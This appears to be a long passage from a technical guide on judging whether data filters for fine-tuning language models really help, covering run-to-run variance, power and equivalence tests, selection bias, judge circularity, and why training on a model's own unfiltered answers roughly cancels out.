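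The evidence for this pattern is limited. The 41 excellent proofs came from six problems and the 25 from five, so one problem could account for much of the difference. The researchers also didn't test removing the same number of traces at random, so some of the change could come from training on fewer traces. They didn't test the hint filter alone either, so its effect on finishing might depend on the fault filter running first. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a larger set of proofs before anyone can trust differences at a single score threshold.

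The predictions are the most useful part of the method, and they take almost no effort. A developer who has read a sample of what a filter rejects can usually guess which behaviour those examples would have taught. If the rejected traces repeat themselves without finishing, the developer can measure how often the trained model stops. If the rejected code calls functions that don't exist, the developer can count how often the model invents them. Writing the guess down before training also keeps the developer from searching through many scores afterwards for one that changed by chance.

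## Deciding whether a difference between runs is real

Suppose a model trained on filtered data scores one point higher than its random control. Two models trained on the same control data would also get different scores, so the developer needs to know how much such runs usually differ before attributing the point to the filter.

### Where chance enters

| Source of variation | How to observe it | Does re-testing one trained model reveal it? |
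|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Train again on the same data with a new seed | No |
| Generated examples | Have the generator write a new pool, then train again | No |
| Subset drawn | Draw a new random control from the pool, then train again | No |
| Finite test set | Test on new questions of the same kind | Only if the questions are new |
| Sampling at evaluation | Have the same model answer the same questions again | Yes |

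Rerunning the benchmark on one trained model is the check that takes the least compute, but it measures only the variation from the evaluation itself. The resulting spread is small and easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the whole comparison.

The largest source of variation between runs differs by experiment. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested fixed models three times each on contest mathematics. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30 problems, while training the model three times gave a standard deviation of 0.3. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three training seeds in the Greek fine-tuning study, where evaluation involved no sampling because the model always chose its most probable word. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five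 seeds on standard language-understanding tasks, and the variance on one task was 18.2, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Fewer studies repeat the generation step. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) taught models to use unfamiliar code libraries from synthetic examples. It repeated the process four times for each of three models, generating a new dataset each time, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.33 to 1.49 points. The method raised one model's score from 23.4% to 47.8%, so chance can't explain the gain, but a typical filter has a much smaller effect.

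Which random subset you draw matters less when the subset is very large. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five random 8.5-billion-token samples from each of three web datasets and trained a small model on each sample. Scores differed little between samples from the same dataset. Scores probably vary more between random controls of a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

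Two runs with the same seed can give different results, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers can change. *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a model to help pick answers to questions, reports that repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by 0.0010 (out of 1). Across three runs with different training-data seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.0054.

A developer rarely needs to measure each source of variation separately, but the repeats should vary everything that the conclusion should generalise over. New training seeds and new random draws are enough for a conclusion about one existing pool, but if the conclusion is about the filter as a permanent part of the pipeline, each repeat should start from a newly generated pool.

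### How many runs an ablation needs

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the scores when the developer repeats one arm, and *n* the number of runs in each arm. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

Power is the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, 80% power requires the true difference *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives

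*n* ≈ 16*s*²/*d*²

If *s* is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference takes 16 runs per arm. With three runs per arm, a common number in published work, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.3 points. The real threshold is higher because the formula treats *s* as known. With only a few runs, the developer has to estimate *s* from the same data and use the t distribution, which requires a larger difference.

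| Runs per arm | Detectable difference, simple formula | With the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3*s* | 3.1*s* |
| 5 | 1.8*s* | 2.0*s* |
| 10 | 1.3*s* | 1.3*s* |
| 16 | 1.0*s* | 1.0*s* |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies the same calculation to software agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%.

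The Cohere experiments on synthetic code used three seeds per arm. If *s* was about 1 point, then according to the table, they could detect the 6-point gain from harder problems and just about detect the 3-point gain from correct answers, but not the half-point changes from loosening the test threshold.

A pilot of three runs gives only a rough estimate of *s*. For the Greek runs, the estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The required number of runs grows with the square of *s*, so if the pilot's estimate is half the true value, the experiment will have only a quarter of the runs it needs.

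A large difference can be clear from a single run, but a small one may not hold up when the runs are repeated. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compares ways of selecting long texts for training. Its best method beat random selection by 4.59 points on one benchmark, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.27. Lower in the ranking, one method scored slightly above two others in a single run but below both when the researchers averaged three runs.

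### Pairing by test question and by run

The filtered and control models normally answer the same test questions, so a paired analysis can estimate the difference between them more precisely. Suppose the filtered model answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly and the control answers 700. If the developer treats these as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. But suppose the models differ on only 60 questions, with the filtered model right on 40 and the control right on 20. The other 940 questions don't favor either model, and the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.8 points.

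The exact McNemar test uses only the 60 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If neither model were better, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that got a given question right. A fair coin gives 40 or more heads in 60 tosses less than 1% of the time, so the difference between these two models is probably real.

A difference between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data may have nothing to do with the filter. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of ways to route text through a language model, trained the same configuration with two seeds and compared the results item by item. Although only the seed had changed, the loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by a statistically significant 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). With one run per arm, a small p-value from a test over questions therefore can't establish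 that the filter caused the gap, however many questions the benchmark has.

A developer can also pair the runs by starting each repeat from a new pool, training both arms on data from that pool with the same seed, and analysing the differences within pairs. If *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of those differences, detecting *d* takes about 8*s*<sub>d</sub>²/*d*² pairs. If paired runs are no more alike than any other two runs, *s*<sub>d</sub>² equals 2*s*², so the formula again gives 16*s*²/*d*². Pairing therefore helps only if the shared pool or seed shifts both arms' results in the same direction. A shared pool may well do this, since a weak pool would hurt both arms. A shared seed probably helps less, because the arms contain different examples and the same seed puts them in different orders.

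*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) analyzes 27 independent attempts by models to improve the software around them, each scored before and after. The score changes had a standard deviation of 11.92, so 27 pairs of scores can detect a change of about 6.4 points. Detecting a 5-point change would take 45 pairs by the simple formula and 47 with the t distribution. The paper estimates that unlimited retests would lower the detectable change only to about 5.9 points, because most of the variation is between attempts. This estimate assumes that every version's score varies between tests as much as one measured version's did.

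### When a null result is evidence

A p-value above 0.05 means the test didn't find a difference, and a small or noisy experiment will miss most real differences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models match the originals, commits in advance not to treat failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

To support a null result, the developer chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and tests whether the true difference is smaller. The standard method, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*.

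Suppose the standard deviation between runs, *s*, is 1 point and the equivalence margin, *m*, is also 1 point. With 16 runs per arm, the interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the observed gap. An observed gap of 0.2 then gives an interval from −0.4 to 0.8, which lies within the margin and supports equivalence. With three runs per arm, the interval extends 1.7 points either side, so even an observed gap of zero would be inconclusive. If the filter has no effect, about 17*s*²/*m*² runs per arm give an 80% chance of showing equivalence, which is about as many runs as it takes to show a gain of size *m*.

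Before seeing the results, the developer has to choose the margin within which two runs count as equivalent, because a small change to it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of configurations and found five equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, but all ten with a margin of 0.03. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which studies whether models give in when users push back, set a margin of 4.5 percentage points beforehand. One comparison met it, and the paper calls this its only confirmed null. In another, the data could only bound the effect to within 15.2 points, so the paper calls the result unresolved.

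Even when nobody has set a margin in advance, researchers can calculate how large an effect the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence. In very large experiments, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for this to happen, so it reports the tightest bound that the data support.

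A filter's margin should be based on its cost. If running an LLM judge over the pool is worth the money only for a gain of at least 1 point, the margin is 1 point. To justify dropping the judge, a developer only needs to show that the filter's gain is below 1 point. A single one-sided test is enough for that, and it needs somewhat fewer runs than also showing that the filter is harmless.

### Five random draws against one run of each method

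In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods of selecting fine-tuning data that don't rely on a stronger outside model. Each method selected 10,000 examples from each of two collections: OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly synthetic examples, and WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B once on each method's selection and averaged six scores from five benchmarks. They drew the random control five times.

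| Model and data | Average of the five random draws | Standard deviation | Best method | Methods above all five draws | Methods below all five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, OpenHermes | 58.1 | 0.8 | 59.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama3, OpenHermes | 53.0 | 0.9 | 53.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2, WildChat | 59.2 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama3, WildChat | 53.4 | 0.6 | 54.6 | 1 | 2 |

They tested each method against the random draws, got p-values from 0.30 to 0.92, and concluded that no method was better than random selection.

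The p-values don't support that conclusion, because the test was very unlikely to detect a difference between methods even if one existed. It appears to pool the scores from all the benchmarks, including their average, into one list. Pooling them this way reproduces the published p-values for the two methods that did best on Qwen2 and WildChat (0.30 and 0.31). But Qwen2 scores about 82 on school mathematics and about 40 on instruction following, and this spread between benchmarks makes differences between methods hard to detect. Even if ZIP, a method that prefers examples with little repetition, had scored 5 points higher on every benchmark, its p-value would have fallen only from 0.31 to about 0.07.

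A test on the averages alone would avoid this problem but would still be weak. With one run against five, the standard error of the difference is *s* × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.9 points when *s* is 0.8. The detectable difference is then about 2.5 points, or more than 3 with a two-sided t-test. Xia and colleagues count a gain of more than 1 point as substantial, but their experiment would usually have missed a gain that small. It also could not have confirmed that a method was within 1 point of random selection.

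The raw scores are more informative than the tests. A method equivalent to random selection would score above all five random draws one time in six and below all five equally often, or about 4 times each in 24 comparisons. The methods scored above all five draws 5 times and below all five 10 times. So the main conclusion, that these methods don't generally beat random selection, looks right, and some of them probably do worse.

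ZIP on WildChat is the exception worth following up, since it beat every random draw with both models. A particular method and dataset would do this by chance one time in 36, but with 12 combinations of method and dataset, the chance that at least one would do it was roughly 30%. With *s* at 0.6, about seven runs per arm would be enough to test for a 1-point gain.

### A verification filter whose lead changed hands

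In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using criticism of its own drafts. A fixed vision-language model, the critic, identifies errors in each draft, and the system rewrites the prompt to correct them. Training then teaches the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the rewritten one. Their filter, which they call verification, generates a new image from the rewritten prompt and keeps the example only if the critic accepts that image. In one run, it kept 29% of attempts.

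An earlier comparison had changed both the filter and the learning rate, so Wu and colleagues ran a matched comparison with the same settings, the same number of training updates and a single seed. The scores are from GenEval2, a set of 800 prompts used to test whether an image contains what the prompt describes.

| Training updates | Verified | Unverified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29.94 | 27.69 | +2.25 |
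| 80 | 36.51 | 33.21 | +3.30 |
| 100 | 35.31 | 37.27 | −1.96 |
| 120 | 36.91 | 36.36 | +0.55 |
| 140 | 36.86 | 39.43 | −2.57 |
| 150 | 39.37 | 37.94 | +1.43 |

Wu and colleagues point out that verification wasn't ahead throughout, but they still say the comparison establishes its effect for this configuration. Their repeated runs suggest that it doesn't. They trained the verified version with three seeds, and the standard deviation of its scores was already 1.04 before any training, when the three models were identical and only the test images differed. It was 3.25 at update 80 and 0.89 at update 150.

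If the unverified version varies as much as the verified one, the standard error of the difference between two single runs at update 150 is about 1.3 points, so the final lead of 1.43 points is about one standard error. Three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so it makes sense to average the variance over the eight checkpoints after training began. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which makes the lead about 0.6 standard errors. Detecting a true gain of 1.43 points would take about 7 runs per arm using the variance at update 150, or about 22 using the averaged variance.

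*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and later checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements of it, so the six rows of the table don't count as six experiments. A lucky run can stay ahead for many checkpoints, so adding up wins across checkpoints wouldn't settle the question, though the changes of lead do show how much the scores fluctuate. The next step that needs the least compute would be to train the unverified version with the other two seeds, so that each arm has three. That would still miss a gain as small as 1.43 points most of the time, but it would reveal a large one.

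### Choosing winners

Choosing which checkpoint to report also introduces bias. In the verification experiment, the verified model scores 1.43 points higher at the final checkpoint, but the unverified model scores 0.06 points higher when each run's best checkpoint is used. Wu and colleagues used the endpoint they had planned, which is safer. In their comparison of correct and wrong solutions, Chandra and colleagues reported each small model's best test accuracy at any point in training. This raises every arm's score, especially that of the arm that fluctuates most. *LODESTAR* avoids the problem by always using the final training step, and it runs its significance tests on the median of its three runs.

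Choosing the best of several filters causes the same bias on a larger scale. The best of *K* equally good options looks better than it is by an expected 1.03 standard deviations when *K* is 4 and 1.77 when *K* is 16 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). When *K* is 8, the figure is about 1.42. So if a developer trains one model for each of eight worthless filters and *s* is 1 point, the best model will beat a typical one by about 1.4 points on average through luck alone. If the developer also runs an independent test of each filter at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests (0.05/8, or about 0.006) controls this, but raises the number of runs needed to detect a real gain.

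Reusing a small test set makes the bias much worse. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Repeatedly adjusting a filter's threshold against the same benchmark is a similar process.

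The bias can also favor the existing recipe. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several models on a test set and then judges an update to that model on the same set. The chosen model's score includes some luck, so the update faces an inflated standard. Some real improvements therefore fail, but false upgrades become rarer. Chen and Li prove that their test keeps false upgrades below the chosen error rate, provided that the team fixes the details of the update before seeing the scores. Similarly, a new filter is at a disadvantage against a baseline that won an earlier comparison on the same benchmark, while the winner of a comparison among new filters has an advantage.

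The best remedy is to compare all the filters using little compute, then retrain only the winner and the random control with new seeds and score them on questions that weren't part of the first stage. Automated searches need the same treatment. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates 15 data recipes in each search. It repeated the whole search three times for one model and reported the median result, 42.23, instead of the best, 42.28. All three searches beat the strongest competing method, which scored 40.54.

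Pre-registration (writing down the plan before training) prevents the less visible choices. For a filtering ablation, the plan should state the arms and their sizes, the number of seeds, the main score, the checkpoint to report, the margin within which a difference counts as null, and when to stop. A developer who keeps adding seeds until the difference is significant will eventually get a significant result by chance, even if filtering has no effect. Chen and Li allow early stopping only when no possible result on the remaining questions could change the decision, so stopping early doesn't affect the error rate. In their experiments, this saved up to 71% of the evaluation budget on updates that made the model worse.

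A plan also makes failed predictions visible. Hu and Tang's pre-registered study confirmed that the bias shrinks as the selection set grows, but its other predictions held only in part or not at all. Hu and Tang had expected larger selection sets to produce greater real gains, which happened on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics.

In their last experiment, Xia and colleagues selected examples by length within clusters of similar text, after noticing that models did better on WildChat, whose conversations are longer. On OpenHermes, Llama3 scored 56.2 with this method, 3.2 points above the average random draw, a gap unlikely to be pure chance. Qwen2 scored 58.2, essentially the same as random selection. Because the idea came from their earlier results, the Llama3 gain needs confirmation on data that played no part in suggesting it.

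### One judge as both filter and grader

Running more seeds doesn't correct for a biased grader. When the same LLM judge selects the training data and scores the trained model, its bias affects both steps. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the filtered data will contain more of them, the model will learn to write them, and its score will rise. This gain could appear with every seed and pass a significance test even if the answers were no better.

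The verification filter in UniEvo-VL has a mild form of this problem because its critic, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, and the automatic scorer for GenEval2 are versions of the same model. Verification could therefore raise the score partly by selecting prompts whose images this family of models tends to approve. Even a grader from a different developer may not be independent if it wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that contamination is common when a judge is related to the model that generated the data, and that judges have difficulty detecting it.

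The usual check is to have judges from other model families score the same outputs again. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide its search for better prompts and to grade the results. It then sampled ten prompts from its own method and ten from a rival, and had other judges score the saved outputs. Its method stayed ahead under every judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the measured gain grew from 0.069 to 0.129 when a judge from another family replaced the original, though on only 12 tasks. An author also labelled 48 items without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge that checked factual support agreed with the author on 80% of them, and most of its errors were too lenient.

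Changing the judge can also change the ranking. When *Agent Seer* (2026) replaced a Gemini judge with a Qwen one, the two judges disagreed about which of seven tools had the least coherent conversations but agreed on the most common type of mistake.

A developer can test for circularity by having two unrelated judges each filter the pool, training a model on each selection, and having both judges grade both models. If each judge gives the higher score to the model trained on its own selections, the gains come at least partly from the judges' biases. If both judges score the same model higher, circularity can't explain the result, though the judges may still share a bias, such as favoring longer answers. Where the task allows, a test without a judge, such as running the model's code, avoids the problem.

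## When the model being trained wrote the data

A developer without a stronger generator can train a model on same-model data, meaning examples the model wrote itself. When a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the updates to its weights cancel out on average, so the model in the unfiltered arm should stay about the same. Almost all of the filtered arm's gain must therefore come from the filter.

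### Why a model's raw answers cancel out

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. Training on a right answer makes right answers more likely, and training on a wrong one makes them less likely. An example changes the weights more when the model gave it a lower probability, so here a right answer has a larger effect than a wrong one. In the simplest case, where a single number inside the model sets its chance of being right, a right answer raises that number by 0.7 units and a wrong answer lowers it by 0.3. If the model writes 100 answers and 30 are right, the right ones raise the number by 21 units in total and the wrong ones lower it by 21, so the two effects cancel.

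The same thing happens to every weight in a real model. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the weights. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along ∇log *p*(*y*) for each example *y*. The average over the model's own answers is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇log *p* equals ∇*p*/*p*, and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this for the choice of each token in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, and it also holds for whole answers.

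A filter changes the average. Let *A* be the probability that an answer passes. Among the answers that pass, *y* appears with frequency *p*(*y*)/*A*, so the average push is

(1/*A*) Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇*A*/*A* = ∇log *A*

where the sum now covers only the passing answers. At the start of training, then, the filtered model moves in the direction that raises the log of its chance of passing the filter. That is true whatever the filter checks. A correctness filter makes right answers likelier, and a filter that happens to favor short answers makes short answers likelier. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, with a reward in place of the filter's verdict.

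Training on the rejected answers moves the model in the opposite direction from training on the kept ones, and in the full pool the two effects cancel. A random control has the same average as the full pool, so training on it should also leave the model near its starting point. With same-model data, comparing the filtered set with its random control is therefore close to comparing training with no training.

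If another generator gets a share *q* of these problems right and the trained model gets a share *p* right, the average push from unfiltered answers in the one-number case is *q* − *p*, so the pushes don't cancel unless the two shares are equal. A perfect filter raises the average to 1 − *p*. The table gives the pushes for a trained model that is right 30% of the time.

| Generator's accuracy | Push from unfiltered answers | Push from correct answers only | Filter's contribution |
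|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 30% (the trained model itself) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A filter can seem essential when tested on data written by the model being trained, and nearly useless on data from a stronger generator, even if it is equally accurate on both. *CuratorKIT* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained one 4-billion-parameter model on data from generators with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without filtering, the trained model's scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, were 0.523, 0.558 and 0.573 respectively. Filtering added 0.016 for the smallest generator and 0.003 for each of the others.

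If the model being trained had written the invented pool, five attempts would leave 4.5 accepted answers for each easy problem and 1.5 for each hard one, giving each easy problem three times the weight. But the model learns less from each accepted answer to an easy problem, because it already gets most easy problems right. In the one-number case, each accepted answer pushes by 0.1 on an easy problem and by 0.7 on a hard one, for a total of 0.45 per easy problem and 1.05 per hard one. Keeping at most one answer per problem changes the totals to 0.1 and 0.58, which increases the hard problems' share of the training signal.

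Filter quality also matters more when the model being trained wrote the data. On a problem that the model gets right 60% of the time, a filter that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives 69% of the push toward right answers that a perfect filter would give. A filter that passes 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives 9%. With a strong generator, the developer would hardly notice the difference between the two filters, because the model learns even from unfiltered text.

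### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation describes only the first training step and assumes unlimited answers drawn from the model exactly as it is, but real pipelines meet none of these conditions.

A real pool has one or a few answers per problem. If the model writes a single answer to a problem it gets right 30% of the time, then trains on that answer over many passes, it learns to give that answer whether or not it is right. Across many such problems, its accuracy stays at about 30%, but its answers to each problem no longer vary.

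The weights also change during training while the data stay the same. This wouldn't matter with unlimited unfiltered answers, since the starting weights already fit those answers best. Training on filtered answers moves the model toward the distribution of its own answers that passed the filter, and the updates shrink as it gets closer.

Clean-up rules also change the weights. When several filters run in sequence, the probabilities of passing each one multiply, so their logs add, and each filter contributes separately to the change in weights. If a developer drops every answer that never finishes, the "unfiltered" arm still trains the model to finish its answers.

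The prompts used to generate the data matter as well. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five solutions to each coding problem in sequence. Each prompt included the earlier solutions and asked for a different one. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompts and trained the model on all five, with no filter. Because of how they were prompted, the five solutions were not a fair sample of what the model would write from the problem alone. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts solves a problem, which they call coverage, rose by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 points on three benchmarks.

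A control run by Fithian and colleagues comes close to testing the cancellation. The model wrote five solutions independently and trained on them in the same way, and coverage changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. These changes are roughly as small as the derivation predicts, though the 3.4-point loss is not negligible and the control's prompts also asked for diverse solutions. When they added a correctness filter to their own method, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose on all three benchmarks while coverage hardly changed. This fits the formula, since a correctness filter raises the chance that a single answer is right.

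### Raw answers that improved a model

The best-known exception to the cancellation is Simple Self-Distillation, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems, then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, without running tests or using a judge. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. All six models they tried improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

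The developers had changed the sampling settings, so the solutions were not a fair sample. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 favors the likely tokens more. Truncation then discards the unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* likeliest, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

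For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the settings were a temperature of 1.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. The table applies them to two invented positions in a program.

| Position | Model's own probabilities | Frequencies in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| One obvious next token | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Several reasonable next tokens | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40%, 34%, 26%, 0% |

The training data never contain a wrong token where the next token is obvious, but where there is a real choice, such as between a loop and a recursive call, several options remain in more even proportions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model improves because it becomes more reliable at the obvious positions and keeps its variety at the open ones. Changing the untrained model's temperature can't have the same effect, since one setting applies to every position. The untrained model scored between 41.3%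 and 43.5% across the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried.

Truncation is a filter applied to every token. At a temperature of 1, training on truncated samples pushes the model along the gradient of the log of the probability it gives to the surviving tokens, which has the same form as the push from a filter on whole answers. Truncation selects by the model's own probabilities instead of by correctness, so it should help most where likely text is also right. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found something like this when it trained models on their own samples. The training seemed to work well on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark where an answer's probability tracks its correctness, and results elsewhere were mixed.

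In shorter runs that varied the settings, the best score with truncation was 49.7%, above every run without it. But the model also improved without truncation. As a stress test, Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and turned truncation off. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many degenerated into multilingual gibberish. The model trained on them still scored 48.1%, a gain of 5.7 points.

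They take this as evidence that correct programs aren't the main source of the gain, which seems right. But the result is harder to reconcile with the rest of their theory. They calculate that a model that perfectly fits untruncated samples behaves like the original model at a different temperature, and changing the original model's temperature gained about a point. The model may fit the gibberish only partly, or some of the gain may be luck, since 48.1% is the best result from a grid of checkpoints and evaluation temperatures.

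The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the main result. Zhang and colleagues explored the sampling settings on LiveCodeBench v6, which has only 131 problems. On the 374 problems of v5, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 on v6, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, gained 0.8. The instruct models do improve, but some of the others gain little.

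Training on code also affected other skills, mostly in the smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on contest mathematics problems and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. A high sampling temperature also does not help with every task. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which trains models to say how sure they are, used a temperature of 1.5 because of similar findings and measured only a modest gain, within its margin of error.

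### Raw answers that made a model worse

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions in mathematics, science and coding, check its own answers, and train on those that passed. The model ran three checks. It guessed the question from the answer and compared the guess with the real question, looked for factual or logical errors, and judged whether the answer fully solved the problem. The model repeated each check, and an answer had to pass every time. If several answers to one question passed, they kept only the first.

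They combined 1, 4 or 8 answers per question with 1, 3 or 5 repeats, which gives nine filtered arms in each subject. Each figure below is the change from the untrained model, averaged over two held-out tests.

| Subject | Unfiltered | Filtered, lowest to highest | Filtered arms that beat unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +1.5 to +8.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Science | +3.3 | +2.3 to +6.6 | 4 of 9 |
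| Code | −1.6 | −1.3 to +4.2 | 9 of 9 |

(The abstract gives gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points, which are sums over the two tests.)

Training on unfiltered answers hurt the model only in coding. In science, five of the nine filtered arms did no better than the unfiltered one, so the paper's general case for filtering is strongest in code, fairly strong in mathematics and weak in science. Each arm was trained only once, and a change of seed can easily move a score by 1.6 points, so the loss in coding may not be real, although the model lost a similar amount on the validation set.

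The derivation predicts no gains from unfiltered data, so the gains in mathematics and science also need an explanation. Lee and Liang removed responses with incomplete reasoning or no final answer from every arm, so even their unfiltered data trained the model to finish its responses. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, which pushes the model toward its more likely tokens.

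One of their results supports limiting the number of answers per question. In mathematics, training on every accepted answer instead of only the first for each question cut the average gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. The extra answers were presumably mostly for questions the model already answered well.

### An experiment that could reconcile the two results

The largest apparent gap between the studies, a gain of 12.9 points against a loss of 1.6, comes from comparing very different models. Lee and Liang's Qwen3-4B wrote out long reasoning before answering. The closest match among Zhang and colleagues' models is Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

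| | Qwen3-30B-Instruct (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B (Lee and Liang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 9,168 |
| Temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truncation | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | top-p 0.95 |
| Removed from "unfiltered" data | empty answers, stubs | empty answers, stubs | unfinished reasoning, missing answers |
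| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Examples seen in training | 80,000 | 9,600 | 256,000 |
| Passes over the data | about 8 | about 1 | up to 28 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v5 | +8.5 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v6 | +12.9 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

The figure of 28 passes assumes one answer per question and no early stopping. Lee and Liang picked checkpoints on a validation set, so the model they scored may have trained for fewer steps. Even so, the coding model could repeat its data many more times than the mathematics model, which had 53,125 questions and would have made about five passes in the same number of steps. The cancellation fails worst when data is repeated, because the model starts to memorize single answers, including the wrong ones. That may be why raw data hurt in coding and not elsewhere, though nobody has tested this explanation.

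Another result from Zhang and colleagues weakens the low temperature as an explanation. They also used a temperature of 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, with stronger truncation, and that model gained 3.5 points on version 6.

One experiment could settle most of this. A developer would take Lee and Liang's Qwen3-4B and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B-Instruct and use the same coding questions, clean-up rule and learning rate for both. Each model would write three pools of answers, one at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, one with Lee and Liang's settings, and one at a temperature of 1.6 with strong truncation. The developer would then train each model on all of the answers in each of its pools, on only those that pass verification, and on a random sample the same size as the verified set. With three seeds for each of the nine arms per model, this would take 54 runs. The developer would save checkpoints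 after one pass through the data and at the end, and would choose each arm's evaluation temperature on separate problems, because Simple Self-Distillation changes which temperature works best.

If repetition caused the damage, a model trained on raw answers sampled at a temperature of 1 should match the untrained model after one pass and do worse after more passes. If the sampling settings explain the gap, raw answers from the high-temperature pool should help both models. For a developer, the most useful result would be whether verification still helps with the high-temperature pool. If it helps little there and a lot elsewhere, verification is largely redundant with truncation, which takes almost no compute.

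### A measured gain from verification

The most careful measurement of a verifier's effect when the generator is closely related to the model being trained comes from image models. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator SD3.5-Medium on pictures from Flow-GRPO, a version of SD3.5-Medium that other researchers had tuned by reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO is much better at counting and placing objects.

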